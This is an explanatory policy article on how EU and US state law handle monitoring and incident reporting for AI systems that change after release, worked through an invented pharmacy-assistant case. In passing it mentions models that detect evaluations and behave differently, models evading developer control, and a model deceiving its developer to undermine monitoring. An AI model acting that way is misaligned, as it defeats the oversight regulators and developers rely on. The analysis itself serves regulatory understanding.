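# Post-market monitoring and incident reporting as a backstop for AI systems that change after release

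## What are monitoring and incident reporting meant to catch once an AI system has been released?

Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of data on how a released product behaves in use. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong with the product, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Aviation and medicine have long relied on both, and the European Union and California have now written versions of them into law for artificial intelligence (AI). AI poses an unusual difficulty because a system often keeps changing after release, so the version people use may differ from the one its developer tested.

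Pre-release assessment is the testing and risk analysis of a model or system before its developer makes it available to users. Testers give one version a set of tasks, try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour and score the results. They choose the tasks, the tools the system can use and the length of each session. The results are evidence about that version under those conditions, and how far they apply to other conditions is a matter of judgement.

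*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions, so a system that passes a test once may fail it later even if nothing has changed. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere. The study, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how often test results are misleading.

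*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people could lose control of AI, compares the behaviours and capabilities that matter where people use a system ($K_{\text{relevant}}$) with those that evaluation has adequately characterised ($K_{\text{assessed}}$). The problem is whatever is in the first set but not the second. The two sets already differ on release day. After that, $K_{\text{relevant}}$ tends to grow, while $K_{\text{assessed}}$ stays the same unless somebody tests again. The paper also separates ability from propensity, since a test can show that a system can do a task without showing when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

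### Four ways a released system changes

The most familiar way for an AI system to change after release is through an update in which the developer replaces the model behind a product, adjusts its standing instructions or adds a feature, often without any action by the customer. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases from vendors and to make sure they could monitor a new feature before it went live.

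Accumulated memory and tools are a second way a system can change after release. Many assistants keep notes on earlier conversations and use them later, and many can now search files, send messages or place orders. The underlying model may be exactly the one the developer tested, but what it does depends on its notes and what its tools let it do.

Further training changes the model itself. Some systems keep learning from use, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on the customer's own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists fine-tuning through a developer's interface as one of the standard levels of access and gives GPT-5 as an example. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 candidate criteria for describing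 AI incidents, which cover, among other things, a model's capacity to evolve before or after deployment.

The remaining way a system can change after release is through an integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into its own product with its own instructions, tools and data. The developer may have tested the model as a general chat assistant, while the integrator's customers use it as a debt adviser or a booking agent.

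An invented case shows how these routes combine. In January a developer releases a general assistant. Its testers have asked it several hundred questions about medicines in a plain chat window, with no memory and no tools, and it has reliably told them to check doses with a pharmacist. In February a pharmacy chain builds the assistant into its app and, because its phone lines are overloaded, instructs it to settle questions in the chat where it can. In March the developer ships an update that makes answers shorter. Users like the change, but many answers now omit the advice to check with a pharmacist, which usually came in the last sentence.

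In April the developer switches on memory. A customer mentions that her doctor has told her to take two tablets a day for this week only, and the assistant stores the note "takes two tablets a day". In May the chain gives the assistant a tool for ordering repeat prescriptions. In June the chain fine-tunes the model on its best-rated conversations, in most of which customers quickly got what they asked for. At the end of the month the same customer asks for "the usual", and the assistant places an order with a dosing note of two tablets a day.

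Nobody here acted recklessly. The January assessment is still accurate for the January version, but the pharmacy chain is now running a different one. Each change might well have passed a test on its own, since the stored note could do little damage until the ordering tool arrived a month later. The update, the ordering tool, the fine-tuning and the chain's instructions each involved a decision, and someone could have run a new assessment then. But the note about two tablets came out of ordinary use, without anyone deciding on it, so there was no obvious occasion for a new test.

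### Monitoring, reporting and corrective action

After release, monitoring is supposed to detect shifts in the assistant's behaviour, reporting informs an authority of them, and corrective action changes, restricts or withdraws the system.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement after a system enters at least partial working operation. They divide it into six kinds, which check different things: whether the system still functions as intended, whether the infrastructure holds up, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society at large. In the pharmacy case, checking that the app answers within two seconds and checking that its answers still mention the pharmacist would both count as monitoring, but only the second would have helped. The legal definition is narrower. Under *Chapter IX*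 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the period after release, a post-market monitoring system consists of a provider's activities to collect and review experience from use to find any need for corrective or preventive action, so collecting data without ever reviewing it would not qualify.

A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so reporting depends on monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that for reports to be accurate and informative, those who file them must have the means to monitor for the event in question. Reports also help monitoring. A small number of models underlie a great many products (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so one fault can appear in all of them. If the pharmacy chain reports that stored notes are turning temporary doses into permanent ones, a hospital that uses the same assistant knows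 what to look for.

A developer that notices a fault can often fix it without telling anyone, and the fix might be just as good. Reporting also lets other people learn of the fault, and lets an authority step in if the fix is poor or does not come. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, while the authority takes measures of its own.

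The weakest point may be the step from noticing a problem to acting on it. One workshop participant in the study by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fixing problems after deployment also disrupts operations, and the measures now available at that stage have limited effect. If the pharmacy chain switches off the ordering tool, for example, it stops thousands of good orders along with the bad ones.

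### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The terms for what monitoring and incident reporting are meant to catch are fairly settled, and most come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that sets common standards. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) surveyed more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments and classified events by whether harm has happened. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. For example, it is an incident if the customer takes the doubled dose and ends up in hospital. The harms they list are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property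 rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance *could plausibly lead* to one of those harms. Once the assistant can place orders, the stored note is a hazard even on days when the customer orders nothing. Hazards carry different levels of risk. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's plain-language guide to these terms, explains that risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences, and gives the example of a chemical plant in a densely populated area. By the same reasoning, the false note poses a greater risk if it concerns a blood thinner than if it concerns a vitamin.

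A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. For example, the pharmacist might notice the odd dose and call the customer. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, which makes sense because no harm has followed. But a near miss is more useful for learning than most hazards because it shows a route to harm that is open in practice and which safeguard held.

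A latent hazard is a dangerous capability or tendency that is present in a released system but has not yet caused an event that anyone noticed. The closest Perset and Aranda come to this idea is their remark that hazards can lie in a system's design, training and operating context, at any stage of its life. Perhaps the fine-tuning in June also left the assistant inclined to approve any order that a customer describes as urgent, and no customer has yet used the word. Unlike the pharmacist's phone call, this inclination leaves no trace to report until a customer triggers it, so a reporting duty that begins with an event would not reveal it before then.

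Whoever designs the scheme must decide which of these a company has to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven dimensions on which such schemes differ, one of which is how far a risk has materialised. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires one of the listed harms, and people disagree about whether that is the right threshold.

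### Supplementing assessment or replacing it

The case for having a backstop is strong. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious adverse outcome. Their second argument seems more interesting. They say a reporting system can pick up new sources of risk without requiring regulators to specify in advance the harms they are watching for. Testers can only test for failures they have thought of, but users like the pharmacy customer can run into other failures just by making a routine request.

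The EU AI Act gives change after release as a separate reason for monitoring. This reason appears in the Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles but do not themselves create duties. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 155* page first gives a general reason, that providers should take experience of use into account when they improve or correct their systems. It then describes post-market monitoring as "also key" to dealing promptly with risks from high-risk systems that continue to "learn" after they reach the market. High-risk systems are those in the uses and products that the Act subjects to its strictest product duties. Read literally, "learn" fits further training and perhaps accumulated memory. A developer update or an integrator's new instructions involve no learning by the system, so the case for monitoring those changes rests on the general reason and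 the recital's statement that monitoring should cover interaction with other software where relevant.

None of this settles how far the backstop can be relied on, and two claims about it are easy to confuse. The weaker claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that duties after release supplement assessment before it. Developers test first and then keep monitoring, because tests miss things. Rao and colleagues say it is necessary to *complement* evaluation before deployment with repeated testing afterwards, and they expect the findings to improve the next round of tests before release.

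The strong claim is that duties after release can replace assessment before release, in whole or in part. Real use is a more realistic test than any laboratory can build, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. For a shopping assistant that recommends the wrong shoe size, learning from complaints is probably good enough. Where the harm is grave, somebody has to notice the fault while the damage is still small and work out what caused it, the news has to reach people able to act, and the remedy has to reach every running copy. That last condition cannot be met for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies or make their users install a fix.

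Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers who do enough testing before release and publish a summary of the results might be exempted from some mandatory reporting. If the system later changes, however, the exemption would rest on tests of a version that may no longer be in use.

Monitoring can take the place of assessment each time a company changes a released system without testing it again, though few developers would announce that they are making this substitution. The pharmacy assistant had a thorough assessment in January. By the end of June it had a different model, a memory, an ordering tool and a new operator, and the only check on that combination was whatever monitoring the developer and the chain were doing.

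## What does EU law require after release?

The AI Act imposes two separate sets of duties after release, and a company may fall under one, both or neither. One set covers high-risk AI systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, these are either safety components of products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices, or systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The other covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

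Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops or commissions a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. In the pharmacy example, the developer is the provider of the model. The pharmacy chain, which offers the app under its own name, is probably both the provider and the deployer of the finished system.

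### Monitoring high-risk systems

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data from deployers and other sources on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the requirements it had to meet before release, including those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A system could meet them and still develop a new kind of fault. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to use monitoring data to look for risks beyond those in its original analysis.

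Monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that the provider prepares before release. The provider therefore has to decide what to watch before it has seen customers use the system. The Act originally required the European Commission to set a binding template for the plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that requirement with a duty to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to its recitals, the change gives providers the room they need to fit monitoring to their own organisations. Authorities will probably find it harder to compare plans as a result.

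Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

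### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

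It is not entirely clear when the reporting deadlines start. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, says they start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established at least a likely causal link. As worded, Article 73 counts the 15 days from awareness alone, but the provider must be aware of a "serious incident", which by definition is one that the AI system led to. A provider that knows a patient was harmed, but not yet whether its software contributed, could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident. If regulators accept that argument, a slow investigation would delay the report.

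The reporting deadline can also depend on when the deployer learns of an incident, since the time runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose a hospital learns on 1 June that a diagnostic system has contributed to a serious injury, and tells the provider on 9 June. If the hospital's awareness counts, the provider must report by 16 June. If "where applicable" covers only cases in which the deployer does the reporting itself, the provider has until 24 June.

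A provider may send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it later. During the investigation that follows, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This matters for AI because a small edit to a system's standing instructions can remove the behaviour investigators need to reproduce. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

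Under the Omnibus, a provider now generally reports incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, if the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office passes the information to the national authority. The time limits for reporting stay the same.

### The four harms in Article 3(49)

The definition of a serious incident covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

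- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** One victim is enough.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.** The disruption has to be both. On a strict reading, a blackout that engineers repair within hours would not qualify.
- **Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** This limb does not contain the word "serious" and does not require an injury. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejects older applicants could meet it, but the provider first has to make a legal judgement that a breach occurred.
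- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Taylor Wessing reports that, for property, the Commission's draft guidance looks at matters such as the significance of what was damaged and how permanent the damage is. For the environment it refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

The word "indirectly" broadens the definition. If the pharmacy customer takes a double dose and ends up in hospital, the assistant will only have placed the order, and a pharmacist will have dispensed the tablets that she swallowed. An indirect link would be enough to satisfy this part of the definition, but Article 73 would apply only if the assistant were a high-risk system.

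Some serious incidents are reported under other EU laws instead of Article 73. For medical devices, Article 73 requires notification only of fundamental-rights incidents, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries and deaths. The same limit applies to providers of AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. An authority would therefore have to combine data from several reporting systems to count all serious AI incidents.

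DLA Piper notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them for this. The Act told the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents these as a way for providers to prepare. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft's purposes for reporting as early warning for authorities, accountability, timely correction and public trust.

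The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by October 2026, so providers should treat the draft's interpretations as provisional.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattack. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't set a deadline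 in days.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, and signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that has not signed is still bound by Article 55, but it has to show compliance in some other way and has not committed to the Code's deadlines.

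Three measures in the Code's chapter on safety and security are relevant to models that change. Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor its model after release to check whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model to help with the monitoring.

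Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment of systemic risk before a model reaches the market. After that, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as after a certain time, when more users gain access, or when the model gains new tools.

Measure 7.6 deals with what happens when the original assessment stops being reliable. Each developer gives the AI Office a model report, which explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

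- a material change in what the model can or tends to do, through further training, new tools or more computing power in use;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

If a deliberate change by the developer triggers the new assessment, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

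On paper, this nearly solves the problem of a test that describes an old version. The Code lists near misses among its triggers and requires a new assessment before a material update. But it has two large limits. The developer itself judges whether a change is material, and the assessment concerns only *systemic* risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The update that shortened the pharmacy assistant's answers could hurt many customers without changing the developer's conclusions about any of these risks.

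Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and integrators how to report incidents directly. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's time limits, which appear below beside those of Article 73.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code, Commitment 9) |
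|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
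| Updates | A complete report after an incomplete one, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No fixed date | Within 60 days of resolution |
| What starts the clock | Awareness of the serious incident by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
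| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, as a way to meet the binding duty to report without undue delay |

The Code goes further than Article 73 in some respects. It gives developers five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if the theft has not yet caused any of the four harms. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The Code also sets fixed dates for follow-up reports, which makes it harder for a developer to file a first report with little detail and then nothing more.

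### What applies in October 2026

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The Omnibus's recitals cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reason.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists both articles as applicable from that date. It also describes the Omnibus as bringing forward the monitoring duty for systems in regulated products. This reading fits the text, since the original Act delayed those systems' "corresponding obligations" until August 2027 and the amended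 version no longer contains that phrase.

Articles 72 and 73 are in force, but they seem likely to have little or no practical effect on high-risk systems until December 2027. Both apply to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed. The requirements that monitoring is supposed to check and the deployer's duties in Article 26 have also been postponed. Article 111(2), as amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems from all of the Act except its prohibitions if the systems reach the market before the relevant Chapter III date and do not undergo significant changes in design after it. The exemption covers a recruitment system released this autumn, for example.

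The exemption can last much longer than that for systems that change without a redesign. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a company that lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the date can keep supplying that type and model as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers all the duties, including the Act's pre-release assessment. Replacing the underlying model would presumably count as a significant change, but the accumulation of notes in a system's memory probably would not. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

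The duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

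For high-risk systems, Article 99(4) sets the same maximum fine for breaches of a list of provisions. The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 and the provider's general duties in Article 16, one of which is to keep a quality management system with procedures for monitoring and reporting. Articles 72 and 73 are not on the list, so penalties for a missed report depend largely on national law. For systems that the AI Office supervises, however, the Omnibus extends the Article 99(4) fines to breaches of any applicable provision.

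The Commission first used its new powers over models on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

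Arab48 reports instead that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their monitoring. It adds that the requests do not imply a breach or a sanction. The Commission has also received at least one incident report. A spokesman quoted in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had filed it, about agents that used a German wiki. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission had announced no enforcement step in response. These are early signs that the Commission will ask questions, but they do not yet show how it will treat a late or poor report.

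### Does any of this cover an ordinary chatbot?

The duties in Article 73 apply only to providers of high-risk systems, so they would not cover a general chatbot whose advice put someone in hospital. A system's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose, and harm after release does not change it. The National Law Review guide puts chatbots in the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. This remains true after December 2027. If a company gives a chatbot a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the company takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

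The main remaining route to an incident report is Article 55, which requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents whether or not the product using the model is high-risk. The requirement works best when the developer also runs the chatbot, because it then receives the complaints and, if it has signed the Code, must monitor the model inside its own products. If the chatbot's model is not classed as having systemic risk, the Act requires no incident report from anyone.

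When an integrator runs the chatbot, information about an incident may never reach the model's developer. The Act requires developers to give integrators documentation about a model's capabilities and limits, but an integrator whose product is not high-risk has no duty to report incidents back to the developer. Signatories to the Code offer reporting channels and search public sources, so they may hear of a case that reaches the newspapers, but an integrator can settle a complaint privately without telling them.

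Other channels fill some of the gap. The European Commission's enforcement announcement describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for integrators. All three take allegations that a company has broken the Act, but a chatbot can give a harmful answer without any company having done so. The Act's recitals also point to the EU's general product safety law as a safety net for products that are not high-risk. That law requires manufacturers to notify authorities of accidents caused by their consumer products, though it is less clear that a chatbot supplied as an online service counts as a consumer product.

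The pharmacy chain's reporting duties would depend largely on whether the assistant counts as a medical device. If it does, and is high-risk for that reason, the chain would report the customer's injury under device law. If it does not, the chain has no duty under the AI Act to report the injury to an authority or to the model's developer. The developer might have 15 days to report it under the Code, but that period would start only when the developer learned that its model was involved.

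## What do US state laws and developers' own frameworks require after release?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. These laws apply according to how much computing power went into a model, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for. Many of the duties in the state laws also depend on the developer's revenue. California's law came first, and the other two copy most of its wording.

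The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes later, so a model can cross the threshold after release.

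A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have several extra duties, including publishing a safety framework.

SB 53 will almost never apply to integrators. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example used far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to fine-tune its model, so the law does not require it to report anything to the state or to the model's developer.

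### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any one of the following:

1. access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changing or stealing them, if somebody is killed or injured as a result;
2. harm that follows when a "catastrophic risk" materialises;
3. "loss of control" of a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone;
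4. a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first limb, a developer whose weights have been stolen does not have to report the theft until it leads to an injury. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives its signatories five days to report the theft. The difference matters because a thief could hold a copy for months before anyone was hurt, and the developer might then be unable to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

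The second limb depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

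- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

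These conditions exclude a lot of serious harm from the definition. Suppose a popular assistant gives thousands of people the same wrong advice about a medicine, and 200 of them end up in hospital. That is four times the number of injuries the definition requires, but each patient was arguably hurt in a separate incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers.

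The Act is less clear about risks that materialise only in part. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack on its own and causes $40 million of damage before somebody stops it, when it could easily have caused more than $1 billion. The conduct fits the Act's definition, but the defined risk is one of harm on the larger scale, so the developer would have a good argument that it did not materialise.

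The third limb has a much lower threshold for harm, because an injury to one person is enough, even if it isn't serious. But the Act does not define "loss of control". In the pharmacy case, a misleading note led the assistant to place a wrong order, using a tool the chain had given it for placing orders. The assistant malfunctioned, but few people would say that anyone had lost control of it.

Only the fourth limb requires no harm, so it is the one place where SB 53 requires developers to report a hazard. It is still narrow. The model has to deceive its *developer*, not just a customer or an integrator. The exception for tests is sensible, since without it a developer would create reportable incidents by looking hard for deception, but it also means that an alarming test result does not have to be reported as an incident, even if the model is already in use. The developer is also the first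 to judge whether the deception shows a "materially increased" risk.

### Deadlines, reports and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 24-hour limit depends on imminent risk, a developer whose model has already killed someone still has the full 15 days if it sees no imminent risk to anyone else. Under the EU's Article 73, a death shortens the limit to 10 days.

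The state must provide a reporting channel that covers four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

This list was evidently not written for systems that change after release. It omits the model's version, what had changed since its last assessment, the likely cause of the incident and what the developer has done about it. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not require developers to investigate a reported incident or take corrective action, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a fix. The office must review the reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

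Members of the public can file reports too, though the office may choose whether to review them. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and the public can report confidentially. A doctor who suspected that a model had caused an injury could therefore tell the state directly, but she would probably not have the logs to show that the incident met the definition.

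Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They could give the state early notice of a dangerous tendency in a model that is also on the market, but SB 53 doesn't require equivalent periodic summaries of risk from public use.

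Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to give details, but a hospital using the same model as the pharmacy chain would not learn of a fault from these reports unless someone in government passed on a warning. The later sections of the law, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, require the office to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and it must not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may struggle to say much about an incident without revealing whose model was involved.

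Civil penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents in the same way, but the Act's penalty section covers only large developers. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU's fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent.

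### When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 contains no general duty to monitor a model after release. The closest requirement is that a large developer's framework describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The legislature states in the Act's opening findings that incident reporting enables monitoring of AI's effects after deployment. The state can learn about those effects from the reports, but the developer can't, because it has to write them.

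The law deals with change after release mainly through transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the longer technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

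SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether a modification counts as substantial. Two developers could therefore make the same change, reach different answers, and both comply with the law.

Whatever test a developer chooses, the duty begins only when the developer *deploys* a version, which means making it available to a third party. A major update to the model would clearly trigger the duty. The duty is harder to apply to an assistant that has accumulated months of notes about its users, because nobody has deployed a new version of the model. The pharmacy chain's instructions and ordering tool would not trigger it, because the chain made those changes and is not a frontier developer.

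Even when the duty applies, the large developer only has to publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so how much testing a modified model gets depends on what that framework requires. The EU Code, by contrast, can require a new assessment before release.

### New York and Illinois

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced most of it before it took effect. The governor signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor (*New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the new text brings the law closer to California's and defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power.

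The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original figures are from *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the new ones are from the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

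Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law. Illinois and New York also use California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a company that has worked out whether an event is reportable in one of the three states will usually know the answer in the other two.

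| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
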